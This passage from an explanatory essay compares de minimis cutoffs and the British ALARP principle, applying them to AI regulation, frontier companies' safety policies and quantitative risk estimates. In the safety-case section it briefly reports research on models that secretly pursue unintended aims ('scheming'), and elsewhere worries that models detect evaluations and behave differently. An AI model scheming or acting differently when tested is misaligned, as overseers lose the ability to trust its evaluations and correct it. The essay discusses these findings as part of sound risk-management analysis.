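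A cutoff also helps people who put life above everything else. Suppose someone believes that no number of cured headaches could justify one death. If they treat death as infinitely bad, then even a tiny chance of death is infinitely bad, which brings back the zero-risk rule, and they can't justify driving to a pharmacy for a friend's painkillers. With a cutoff, they can ignore the chance of a fatal crash and still refuse to trade a life for any number of headaches.

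But the size of the probability doesn't seem to be what makes the drive acceptable. Smith imagines choosing a revolver at random from a huge collection, in which only one gun holds a single bullet, and pointing it at an innocent person to get the painkillers. With enough revolvers, the chance of a death is lower than on the drive, but hardly anyone would think the risk could be ignored.

Smith therefore proposes ignoring outcomes that are sufficiently abnormal, meaning that they would need a special explanation. A fatal crash on a short drive would need one, such as failed brakes, but a bullet in the chosen chamber would not, because the bullet had to be in some chamber. This also deals with the asbestos example, since finding asbestos of either colour is no more normal than finding the more normal colour.

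Lundgren and Stefánsson object that very severe dangers are often abnormal, and give extreme levels of radon as an example. Smith answers that abnormality depends on the evidence. A high reading would not be abnormal if we knew only that average levels are low, but it would be if the building materials had tested clean. He accepts that his theory sometimes allows people to ignore the possibility of an extreme disaster, and thinks this is right. For example, a shopper shouldn't choose a supermarket based on which route is less likely to lead to a collision with a diplomat that starts a nuclear war.

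This account is plausible for shopping but dangerous for safety regulation. The Buncefield explosion required both a stuck gauge and a safety switch without its padlock. Most industrial disasters need a special explanation of this kind, and safety engineers' job includes thinking of such explanations beforehand. The example of the stranger with the wallet supports, at most, a cutoff for stories with almost no evidence. It doesn't give regulators a reason to ignore a one-in-a-million cancer risk that they can estimate from evidence.

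### When a cutoff is still useful

Applying the cutoff to total risk solves part of the problem of small risks adding up. If a regulator ignores a chemical only when it would cause fewer than 0.1 deaths a year in the whole population, for example, it can't ignore one that would cause 60. For many chemicals at once, the regulator could cap each person's total risk at 1 in 100,000 a year and allow up to ten sources at one in a million each. As Lundgren and Stefánsson rightly note, nobody can predict every future source, so the regulator could keep some of the allowance in reserve and tighten the individual limits if too many sources appear. This is cruder than the assessment they demand, but much better than judging each source alone.

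Like any de minimis rule, a cutoff on total risk still ignores how cheaply somebody could reduce the risk. It can help a regulator decide what to study, but it is a poor reason to refuse a known, cheap improvement.

Another defence treats cutoffs as a way to ration attention. In *On the foundation and use of the de minimis principle* (2022), Aven and Seif defend the principle as useful in practical risk analysis. Lundgren and Stefánsson answered them in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (2022), whose title refers to the idea of ignoring a small risk only when the evidence about it is good enough. Such a condition would help with dangers that analysts have overlooked or misjudged, but not with small risks adding up across a population, because 60 people would still die each year even if everyone were certain that the risk was one in a million.

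Despite these objections, a cutoff can still be used to ration attention if people can reopen the question. HSE reopened it for gas when landlords skipped cheap safety checks, although the average risk from gas was broadly acceptable. But a cutoff used this way, like ONR's focus levels, only determines where inspectors look first.

A cutoff that removes the duty needs a better reason, and the effort that checking takes can be one. Adler accepts that officials have limited time, but argues that they can't know whether a full analysis is worth the effort without knowing what it would find, which they could learn only by carrying it out.

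Regulators can often decide whether a risk is worth analysing by working out the most that an analysis could achieve. Suppose a full study of a chemical costs £200,000. The chemical reaches 1,000 people for 25 years, and the risk to each is certainly no more than one in a million a year. Even a free and perfect remedy would prevent at most 0.025 deaths, worth £62,500, so the regulator can skip the study without knowing its results. If the same chemical reached 60 million people, a perfect remedy could be worth £150 million a year, so skipping the study would be reckless.

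This argument holds up better than a fixed cutoff when many small risks are added together. A thousand such chemicals, each reaching a different 1,000 people, would cause up to 25 deaths over the 25 years. Preventing all 25 would be worth £62.5 million, but studying all the chemicals would cost £200 million. Costs and benefits both grow in proportion to the number of chemicals, so leaving all thousand unstudied is as sensible as leaving one unstudied.

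A cutoff depends on an honest upper estimate of the risk. Adler doubts that cutoffs restrain officials who want a particular result, because checking a risk assessment is much harder than checking whether a car is doing 55 miles an hour. A company would also be tempted to skew the estimate, since one low figure could free it from further scrutiny. The regulator would have to set the upper estimate itself or make the company prove it.

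The comparison of costs also fails if all thousand chemicals reach the same 1,000 people. Each person's risk would then be 1 in 1,000 a year, and the chemicals would kill about 25 of them over the 25 years. By the same calculation, a separate study of each chemical still wouldn't be worth the money. To protect those people, the regulator needs a limit on each person's total risk from all the chemicals.

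## What do AI laws and company policies say about acceptable risk?

The European Union's AI Act bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring by governments, and leaves most others almost unregulated. The "high-risk" systems in between include software that sifts job applications, grades exams, scores borrowers or helps to run a power grid. Companies may sell these systems, but they must manage the risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

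*Article 9*, in the European Commission's official online edition of the Act, gives the current wording of the test. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks, estimate them and adopt measures against them. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable" for each hazard and for the system as a whole.

The article doesn't specify who judges whether a risk is acceptable. In practice the provider judges first, because it runs the whole process and can usually certify its own system, though a regulator may disagree later. Providers must also test their systems against "probabilistic thresholds" they set in advance. The developer of a hospital triage system might therefore have to state how often the system may miss an emergency, but the Act doesn't specify what rate is low enough.

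No company has had to pass this test yet. The National Law Review reports that a July 2026 amendment postponed the duties for stand-alone systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery, they start on 2 August 2028. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives Europe's standards bodies time to write detailed standards. The duties will apply on those dates even if the standards are late, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. The standards will probably be too general to specify how much risk is acceptable in a particular system.

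### From "as far as possible" to "technically feasible"

The European Commission's first draft was closer to a zero-risk rule. The table compares it with the European Parliament's amendments and the final law.

| | Commission's draft, 2021 | Parliament's amendments, 2023 | Final law, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for the remaining risk | "judged acceptable" | "reasonably judged to be acceptable" | "judged to be acceptable" |
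| How far design must reduce risk | "as far as possible" | "as far as technically feasible" | "in as far as technically feasible" |
| Does the article mention weighing safety measures against the system's benefits? | No | Yes | No |

Suppose the triage system's developer could add a second check that would prevent one death a year, a benefit valued at £2.5 million. If the check cost £40 million a year, 16 times the benefit, ALARP wouldn't require it even with a disproportion factor of 10. The draft would have required it because the check is possible. If the check cost £4 million a year, an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it, but ALARP with a factor of 2 would require it.

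Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, argued that the draft's requirement to reduce risk "as far as possible" was unworkable because a developer can always add one more precaution. They pointed to European law on medical devices, which had the same requirement. The international standard for managing medical device risks had treated the phrase as similar to ALARP. The European Commission objected in 2010, and the European edition of the standard then ruled out "economic considerations".

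Manufacturers still had to stop reducing risk at some point, and the bodies that certify medical devices complained that nobody knew where that point was. Some consultants told manufacturers to put the economic analysis in a separate document, so a rule meant to stop companies from trading safety for money had encouraged them to hide that they were doing it.

The draft AI Act also required providers to consider the "state of the art", which could have limited how far they had to reduce risk. Fraser and Bello y Villarino objected that this would let the industry set its own standard. In early 2023, for example, Google said it would "recalibrate" the risk it was willing to accept from AI because it was worried about competition from OpenAI.

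They preferred a test of reasonableness, borrowed from negligence law. It considers how likely and severe the harm is, what a precaution costs, and how much the precaution would reduce the system's usefulness. For example, a triage system that labelled every patient an emergency would never miss one, but it would be useless. The test can also be stricter than the draft, because a reasonable provider wouldn't release a system that remains very dangerous after every possible precaution and brings little benefit.

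One objection to letting companies weigh risk against cost is that they also pay for the precautions. Fraser and Bello y Villarino accept that this is a strong objection, and that a phrase like "as far as possible" at least serves as a warning against skimping on safety. They propose giving safety more weight than cost and involving regulators and the people affected. They suggest ALARP as a compromise, partly because its disproportion factor can rise with the risk, which suits a technology with a small chance of very serious harm.

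The final law reflects only part of this argument. It dropped "as far as possible" but did not adopt Parliament's word "reasonably" in the test for the remaining risk. Its phrase "technically feasible" could still be very strict, because read literally it is closer to "physically possible" than to "reasonably practicable", the two standards that Asquith contrasted in *Edwards*. But Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can "reasonably" reduce through design or information, and it calls for "an appropriate balance" between measures. Lawyers disagree about whether this lets a provider reject a precaution because of its cost.

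### ALARP without the name

Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, reads the Act as a version of the tolerability framework, in which the banned uses are intolerable, the high-risk systems are in the ALARP region, and all other systems are more or less broadly acceptable.

This would be a sensible way to apply Article 9, but the article doesn't mention gross disproportion, and a court could choose a different test. The Act also differs from HSE's framework in sorting systems mainly by their use rather than by the estimated chance of death. A plant can move to a lower HSE region by becoming safer, but a tool for sifting job applications stays in the Act's high-risk category even if its developer halves the error rate.

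Many of the harms are also hard to put on HSE's scale, which measures the risk of death. An unfair job rejection can't be expressed that way, and the Act gives no figure for how many such errors are acceptable.

In Britain, the original duty under the 1974 Act already covers AI at work, because it applies whatever technology an employer uses. HSE expects companies whose use of AI affects health and safety to assess the risk and reduce it so far as is reasonably practicable. A warehouse that installs AI-controlled robots therefore has the same duty to its workers as one that installs forklift trucks.

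### Criteria written in advance

Article 9 doesn't cover general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. The Act has separate duties for the most advanced of these models, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations is in this group. Companies can show that they meet these duties by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which is voluntary.

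Commitment 4 of the code requires a company to specify "systemic risk acceptance criteria" and apply them when deciding whether to develop, release or use a model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the criteria must include measurable risk tiers based on what the model can do. The company must define the tiers in advance and should release the model only if every systemic risk is acceptable.

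The company still chooses how much risk to accept. Setting the criteria in advance prevents it from loosening them when a profitable model fails, but not from choosing loose criteria at the start. British nuclear operators also make the initial case that their plants are safe enough, but they have to satisfy ONR's inspectors, who apply boundaries the operators did not choose.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

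The code's tiers are based on capabilities because those are easier to test than risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares capability thresholds with risk thresholds, which limit the probability and severity of harm. A capability threshold is an ability that triggers extra safeguards if a model has it, such as being able to give a novice useful help with a biological weapon.

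"Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" (2024) recommends using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. A company or regulator would decide how much risk is acceptable, map the ways a model could cause harm, and work out which capabilities would push the risk over that limit. The company would then test mainly for those capabilities.

In an invented example, a government decides that an AI model may add no more than 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a successful biological attack. Analysts think that 20 groups attempt an attack each year, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding without AI. The chance of a successful attack without AI is then about 1 in 5,000 a year.

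A model that made each group three times as likely to succeed would add a risk of 1 in 2,500, which is within the limit, but one that made them ten times as likely would add about 1 in 560, which is too much. The capability threshold is therefore a sixfold increase, where the added risk reaches the limit. The company could still release the more capable model if its safeguards kept 18 of the 20 groups from getting any help, because the added risk would then be about 1 in 5,600.

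The threshold's reliability depends on the estimates behind it. If 200 groups were trying instead of 20, a model would reach the same limit after making each group only one and a half times as likely to succeed. Koessler and colleagues therefore argue that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them until the estimates improve.

A company that sets a capability threshold without estimating risk could unknowingly accept a far greater danger from cyberattacks than from biological weapons. It could also be too strict about a capability that few people have the means or the wish to misuse. Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and paid much less attention to how likely that harm was.

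### What the companies have promised

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind built their safety policies around capability thresholds and were still using them in August 2025. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, a comparison by Behrens and Özcan for the International Center for Future Generations, found no numerical limits based on likelihood and severity in the policies published by October 2024.

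Similar thresholds could have different consequences. Under their 2024 policies, Anthropic would have stopped developing and deploying a model that significantly helped people with basic scientific training to make a biological weapon, until it had adequate safeguards. At a comparable threshold, OpenAI would have held back the release but could have continued development. It would have stopped development only for more dangerous capabilities, such as helping an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat. The difference matters because someone could steal an unreleased model.

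Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, matched levels of capability with the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic has since changed its approach.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, dropped the company's commitment to pause unilaterally. It separates what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry from the company's own plans, which include a safety roadmap and regular reports on risk. The employee who led the rewrite wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. He or she also accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it would pause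 whatever its competitors did.

The argument about competitors resembles the problem with closing the solvent tank, where lorries might bring the same danger back to the street. If one developer pauses and a less careful one takes its customers, the public may be no safer. But every developer can make this argument, and if they all do, nobody pauses. British law doesn't let an employer skip a reasonably practicable precaution because a rival has skipped it, so a careful company doesn't bear the cost alone.

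The revised policy relies more on disclosure and outside review. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request external reviews of its risk reports. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, keeps the roadmap, the reports and the external reviews. A report can show the public how much risk a company is taking, but it doesn't limit that risk.

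### Who sets the limit in other industries

Behrens and Özcan compared AI with nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. They chose these industries because their products can harm the public, sometimes across borders, and because each has a mature system for managing risk. In all four, governments commonly decide how much risk is acceptable, and companies must show they meet the standard. Regulators keep checking after the product is on sale or the plant is running.

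AI companies, by contrast, were defining acceptable risk themselves, and governments tested models only if the companies let them. Behrens and Özcan call this "an inversion" of normal practice. The Code of Practice has since added a public framework, but companies still decide what risk is acceptable.

The other industries vary in how much they rely on fixed numbers. American nuclear operators must show that the chance of damage to a reactor's core is below 1 in 10,000 a year, while Britain relies more on ALARP. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours, according to Koessler and colleagues. At that rate, an airline that flew a million hours a year would average one such failure every thousand years.

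Governments also had experience to draw on when they set these limits. HSE could count deaths among miners and roofers before it chose 1 in 1,000, but nobody has comparable statistics for an AI catastrophe. The lack of data makes a limit harder to choose, but it isn't a reason to let the company that profits from the model choose it.

### What experts said they wanted

Experts broadly agree that companies shouldn't set risk limits alone. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, invited 379 specialists to take part in autumn 2024, of whom 166 did and 116 finished the questionnaire. The participants came from universities, governments, companies and civil society, and rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

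| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify whether a system exceeds a threshold | 1.56 |
| There should be a level above which risk is unacceptable | 1.25 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, affected people and others should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| There should be a level below which risk is broadly acceptable | 0.91 |
| Between the two, companies should add safeguards unless the cost is grossly disproportionate | 0.90 |
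| A system that exceeds a risk threshold should never be deployed | 0.00 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The fifth statement expresses the ALARP principle, so the experts supported all three parts of the British framework. They were less sure how to choose the boundaries. Expert opinion, limits from other industries and cost-benefit analysis each scored about 0.6, while basing the boundaries on the risks people accept in everyday life scored almost zero.

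The experts were neutral on a strict ban on deployment, which seems odd given their support for a level of "unacceptable" risk. Schuett and colleagues attribute this neutrality mainly to doubts about whether anyone can estimate the risk reliably. The experts also worried that companies would understate risks to stay below a threshold (1.44).

The survey probably overstates enthusiasm for thresholds. It didn't ask whether thresholds were a good idea, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that its questions may have implied they were. People who dislike thresholds may also have been less likely to answer 98 questions about them.

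### As safe as a careful driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles for driverless cars. The principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make the roads safer overall.

This test is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Suppose average drivers cause one death every 200 million miles and careful ones cause one every 300 million. A car that caused one every 250 million miles would save lives if it replaced drivers at random, but it would fail the test.

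To be 95% confident from crash records alone that the car was as safe as the careful drivers, its manufacturer would need about 900 million miles of driving without a death. Regulators therefore have to rely on other evidence too, such as minor crashes and simulations.

Like the French rule for new railways, this standard doesn't by itself require cheap improvements once it is met, and it needs a point of comparison. A regulator could hold a triage system to the standard of a careful nurse. But no careful and competent human has talked to millions of strangers at once, so the comparison gives little guidance about how much a chatbot may add to the risk of a biological attack.

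### One in a hundred million

Few people have proposed a numerical limit on catastrophic AI risk. Koessler and colleagues describe a limit on how far a model may raise the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage, but they don't give values for the probability or the damage. In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index in late 2025, the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked companies to prove that they could reduce the risk of losing control of their systems to one in a hundred million a year, which he said was in line with the requirements for nuclear reactors.

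The figure is stricter than some of those requirements. Behrens and Özcan put the American limit on the chance of a large radiation release at one in a million a year, a hundred times higher than this figure. A stricter limit makes sense if losing control of an AI system could kill far more people than a reactor accident, but we can't work out how much stricter it should be from the nuclear limit alone.

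HSE's limit for societal risk, 50 deaths once in 5,000 years, offers one way to estimate an acceptable risk for larger accidents. If accidents must become rarer in proportion to the number of deaths, one that kills a million people may happen no more than once in 100 million years, which matches Russell's figure. One that kills all eight billion people on Earth may happen no more than once in 800 billion years. HSE didn't design its limit for dangers like these, so the figures are only a rough guide.

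Still, the numbers in this debate can be far apart. Koessler and colleagues illustrate the kind of risk a company might accept with a hypothetical model that adds 0.01% to the chance that somebody acquires a biological weapon. If that is the added risk each year, and one such weapon in a hundred kills a million people, the model would add a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths every year, a hundred times what HSE's line would allow.

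## Does ALARP reasoning work for advanced AI?

ALARP is practical at a chemical plant partly because of conditions outside the duty itself. Engineers can roughly estimate the risk, the industry has agreed on many precautions, and one company is clearly responsible. The harm from even the worst accident is limited, the danger changes slowly, and inspectors can close the site. The table shows how far these conditions hold for AI that does one defined job, such as driving a warehouse truck, and for the catastrophes people fear from the most capable general-purpose models.

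| Condition | Chemical plant | AI with one defined job | Catastrophe from an advanced model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A credible estimate of risk | Rough, perhaps wrong by a factor of ten | Often possible from accident records and trials | Experts can differ by a factor of 100 or more |
| Settled good practice | Yes | Partly, from similar machines | No |
| A clear dutyholder | The operator | Usually the employer | Developers, businesses and users share control |
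| A bounded worst case | Yes | Usually | Possibly everyone on Earth |
| A hazard that changes slowly | Yes | Depends on how often the software changes | No |
| A regulator able to say no | Yes | Yes, under existing law | Only partly |

### An AI with one job

Suppose 200 people work around AI-controlled trucks in a warehouse, and each has a 1 in 20,000 chance a year of dying in a collision with one. Over ten years, the expected toll is 0.1 deaths, valued at £250,000. The company must install barriers that cost £100,000 and remove 80% of the risk. A new vision system that costs £3 million would halve the remaining risk, a benefit worth only £25,000, so the company does not have to buy it.

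*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) proposes this kind of comparison for complex models in safety-critical work. It defines "model risk" as the expected harm from wrong or misused outputs, and also counts the model's benefits. The warehouse could therefore take into account the accidents that human drivers would have caused.

A company doesn't have to understand how an AI works if a simpler device can contain the AI's mistakes. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) recommends "guards", independent checks that keep a system within safe limits. If an AI controlled the filling of a solvent tank, for example, a separate switch could stop the pump at a set level. If the AI would overfill the tank once a year and the switch fails once in every 10,000 times it is needed, the tank overflows about once in 10,000 years, provided that nothing makes both fail at once.

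ALARP also works well for tiny risks spread over many people. A chatbot that gives fatal medical advice to one user in 50 million each year poses a negligible risk to each user. But with 500 million users, it causes ten deaths a year, and preventing them is worth £25 million. A de minimis rule might ignore this risk, but ALARP would require any cheap remedy.

ALARP fits less well when harms build up slowly or have no obvious price. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, write that developers often test their safeguards on short interactions. They cite the case of a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after ChatGPT had given harmful advice over months of separate chats. A test of any single conversation could have missed the pattern. They also note that discrimination is hard to express as a probability and a severity, so a company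 would struggle to compare it with the cost of a precaution.

### What aircraft engineers can lend

Bloomfield and Rushby have spent decades assessing critical systems such as flight controls. They divide the engineers' work into eight steps:

1. Describe the system's surroundings.
2. State what the system must do.
3. Look for hazards.
4. Write safety requirements.
5. Check that the requirements deal with every hazard.
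6. Specify how the system will work.
7. Verify that it does work that way.
8. Assemble the overall argument that it is safe.

Aircraft engineers are so good at the seventh step that no modern aircraft has crashed because of a failure at that step. Crashes come from hazards that the requirements missed. The designers of the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor.

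With AI, the sixth and seventh steps are difficult because nobody understands in detail how a trained model produces its outputs. With a general-purpose model, the first five are difficult too, because its developer doesn't know where people will use it. A developer can still test the model from the outside, but Bloomfield and Rushby think such tests provide very little confidence. To be 95% sure that a model does something dangerous less than once in 10,000 requests, a developer needs about 30,000 realistic tests without a failure, or three billion if the rate must be below one in a billion.

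Models may also behave differently during tests. Some of the 22 experts at a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) worried that models can detect when they are being evaluated.

Nuclear engineers limit the accidents they must consider by choosing the worst events a plant has to withstand, such as the largest credible tsunami. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone can easily draw up an adequate list of such events for AI. They suggest studying representative uses in detail and building guards around the model. A reactor's guard can measure temperature and pressure, but no equally simple measurement shows whether an answer about viruses will help a student or a terrorist.

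### Who owes the duty, and who enforces it?

Several parties can control an AI system in turn. For example, one company trains the model, another connects it to customers' bank accounts, and a criminal tricks it into making a payment. A law could require each company to reduce the risks it controls, but this stops working if the developer publishes the model for anyone to download. The developer can't recall every copy, so it must take nearly all its precautions before release.

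Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The experts assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose models and to governments and other rule-makers, but considered users and the general public the most vulnerable. This mismatch is one reason to apply a disproportion factor to AI developers too.

Companies have not settled on a standard that an inspector could enforce. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 4% on setting a risk tolerance because its terms were "vague and discretionary". If a regulator accepted the industry's current habits as relevant good practice, the result could resemble the factory noise case, in which an outdated code protected employers while their workers lost their hearing.

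Governments can intervene, though. On 12 June 2026 the United States suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The models returned on 1 July. But the government used export controls after the models had been released, whereas a nuclear operator must satisfy inspectors before operating. In the institute's survey, which closed shortly before the suspension, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, Britain or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030.

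Even with the power to block a model, an ALARP regulator would still need the staff and access to judge whether one more safeguard was worth its cost.

### Putting numbers on the risk

Researchers have begun to estimate the damage from AI instead of only testing what models can do. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) covers nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by governments. For each, the researchers estimated the number of attackers, how many times a year each one tries, the chance of success and the damage per successful attack. Multiplying the four gives the expected damage per year. They then estimated how each number would change if the attackers had an AI that could solve particular tasks from two public tests of hacking skill.

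Nine security experts made the estimates for ransomware attacks on small businesses in a Delphi study. They gave a best guess and a plausible range for each number, discussed their reasons, and then revised their answers. For the other scenarios, the researchers used an AI model to simulate five experts. A computer then drew random values from the ranges many times to show how widely the total damage might vary.

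In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI available in late 2025 increased the expected damage. In the other two, the damage appeared to fall, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the estimates without AI did. Human experts also made estimates for ransomware, and they expected a much larger increase than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures, which they published so that experts could see where they disagree.

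Small disagreements about each of four numbers become large when analysts multiply them. Suppose attacks of one kind cause £10 million of damage a year without AI. One expert thinks AI raises each number by 20%, which roughly doubles the damage and adds £11 million. Another thinks AI doubles each number, which adds £150 million. A safeguard that costs £30 million and halves the added damage would prevent about £5 million of damage by the first estimate and £75 million by the second. With a disproportion factor of 2, the developer could omit the safeguard under the first estimate but not under the second.

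Cybersecurity is one of the easier cases for ALARP reasoning. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that experts on cyberattacks can draw on decades of incident records, while experts on biological weapons must reason about attacks that have never happened.

Estimates vary even more for the largest disasters. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes 22 forecasters and specialists who discussed their disagreements at length. The concerned group put the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%, a more than 160-fold difference.

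*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends Bayesian methods, which start from an expert's estimate and update it as evidence arrives. But evidence may take a long time to settle such a large disagreement. Suppose researchers observe a behaviour that is ten times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. The concerned group should then raise its estimate from 20% to 71%, and the sceptical group from 0.12% to 1.2%.

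Two surveys from 2026 are also hard to reconcile. Saeri and colleagues found an average estimate of 21.5% for the chance that dangerous AI capabilities cause a catastrophe within five years, such as a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or severe damage to something like democracy. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about an event that kills only 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. Its experts' median estimates were a 62% chance of such an event by 2050 and, if one happens at all, a one-in-four chance that it happens by 2031. Together these imply about a 15% chance by 2031. The first panel therefore gave a higher probability to a catastrophe that would usually have to be much larger. This may be partly because the first survey also counted harms other than death and financial loss.

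### From a tolerance to a safeguard

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, explains how a developer could use such estimates. The developer first states how much risk it will tolerate. It then chooses one measurable sign of danger, such as a score on a hacking test, and one measurable sign of protection, such as the share of harmful requests its safeguards stop. A risk model gives the protection required for any tolerance and level of danger.

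In an invented example, the tolerance is £100 million a year in damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks. Analysts estimate that a model with a certain test score would cause £1 billion of damage without safeguards, so the safeguards must prevent 90% of it. A more capable successor that would cause £5 billion needs safeguards that prevent 98%. If the developer can't achieve that, Campos and colleagues say it must pause development.

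Like any risk limit, the tolerance gives a developer that meets it no reason to reduce risk further. The developer could refuse to spend £1 million on a filter that would raise the first model's protection from 90% to 95% and prevent another £50 million of damage a year. A regulator could fix this by applying ALARP to risks below the tolerance, using the same risk model.

The result still depends on the risk tolerance. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set it through a democratic process. As an example, they suggest a maximum 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Over ten years, that would allow about a 65% chance of at least one such attack.

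Developers can do much of this work before they finish training a model, which helps them keep up with rapid progress. But the estimates go out of date quickly. Jackson and colleagues also warn that as attackers adopt AI, analysts will find it harder to tell how much damage those attackers would have done without it.

*CENTRY* (2026) proposed a "risk budget" that limits how much risk each part of an AI system may contribute. The budget relies on ratings of the system's data, hardware and models rather than direct observation of harm or its probability. These ratings might show that a system has become more dangerous, but ALARP also requires an estimate of how much harm a safeguard would prevent.

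### Safety cases for advanced models

AI developers and Britain's AI Security Institute are interested in safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that safety cases for AI often concentrate on the moment of release and rely on tests that found nothing dangerous in the finished model. Aircraft makers rely on tests too, but their safety cases also include decisions they made throughout the design. An AI developer could similarly explain what it removed from the training data, why it chose one design over another and how it will monitor the model after release.

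They also criticise a proposed safety case that claims an AI system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" and offers evidence without explaining how it supports the claim. An ALARP case would make the more modest claim that some risk remains and that reducing it further would cost far too much.

Feakins and colleagues give "scheming" as one example, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developer didn't intend. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, reported that training reduced the measured rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Feakins and colleagues suggest that the developer may accept the remainder as residual risk. Under the British duty, however, the developer would first have to show which other measures it had considered and why their costs were grossly disproportionate. A 1% rate in tests also doesn't mean a 1% chance of disaster, because the rate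 and the consequences may differ in real use.

Ziosi and colleagues doubt that safety cases suit a technology that changes as fast as AI. A safety case can't rule out dangers that nobody has thought of, as the Buncefield explosion showed, and it may make people feel safer than they are. Jackson and colleagues see a narrower role for safety cases, which would organise evidence from risk models but not replace them.

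### When the worst case is everyone

Feakins and colleagues point out that if a model has any chance of causing human extinction, a risk assessment might treat the severity as infinite, which would amount to a zero-risk rule. They think ALARP eases this problem because a developer may stop when further precautions would be grossly disproportionate. But no finite cost is disproportionate to an infinite harm, so ALARP helps only if somebody gives extinction a finite value, and Britain's usual method produces a very large one.

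With 8.2 billion people alive, reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million prevents 8,200 deaths on average. At £2 million per death, slightly less than the value in the earlier examples, preventing them is worth about £16 billion. With a disproportion factor of 10, a developer might have to spend £160 billion. Even a reduction of one in a billion could justify spending £160 million.

A developer could almost never prove that another month of testing would reduce the risk by less than one in a billion. Since it has the burden of proof, it would have to keep adding precautions, and the ALARP duty would come close to a zero-risk rule. British law excludes risks that are "trivial or fanciful", but that exclusion would probably not cover AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert gives a 2% chance that by 2100 AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than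 a tenth of humanity, even if AI progresses slowly.

HSE's limit on societal risk leads to a similar result. Extended to human extinction, the limit would be a chance of roughly one in a trillion per year, and no amount of testing could show that a developer had met it.

Both calculations are only illustrations, because the loss of everyone at once is far outside the range these rules were made to measure.

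HSE's limit on individual risk is easier to apply to AI, because it concerns one person's chance of death. The table converts the survey's median forecasts into an average person's yearly risk, assuming that a catastrophe kills exactly a tenth of the population. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030.

| Forecast period | Chance of catastrophe, slow progress | Yearly risk per person | Chance of catastrophe, rapid progress | Yearly risk per person |
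|---|---|---|---|---|
| To 2030 | 0.08% | 1 in 57,000 | 1% | 1 in 4,500 |
| To 2050 | 1% | 1 in 25,000 | 5% | 1 in 4,900 |
| To 2100 | 2% | 1 in 37,000 | 10% | 1 in 7,500 |

HSE's limit for the public is 1 in 10,000. All the slow-progress figures fall below it, in the region where a risk is tolerable if ALARP, and all the rapid-progress figures are above it and therefore intolerable. The comparison may understate the risk from AI, because a catastrophe could kill far more than a tenth of humanity, but it is also harsh on AI, because the forecasts cover every AI system in the world and HSE's limit covers one plant. The forecasts are also opinions, and the sceptics may be right. If the rapid-progress figures are roughly correct, though, a developer can't defend itself under HSE's framework merely by showing that it has taken every reasonably practicable precaution, because the risk must first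 be below the limit.

### "Our rivals would do it anyway"

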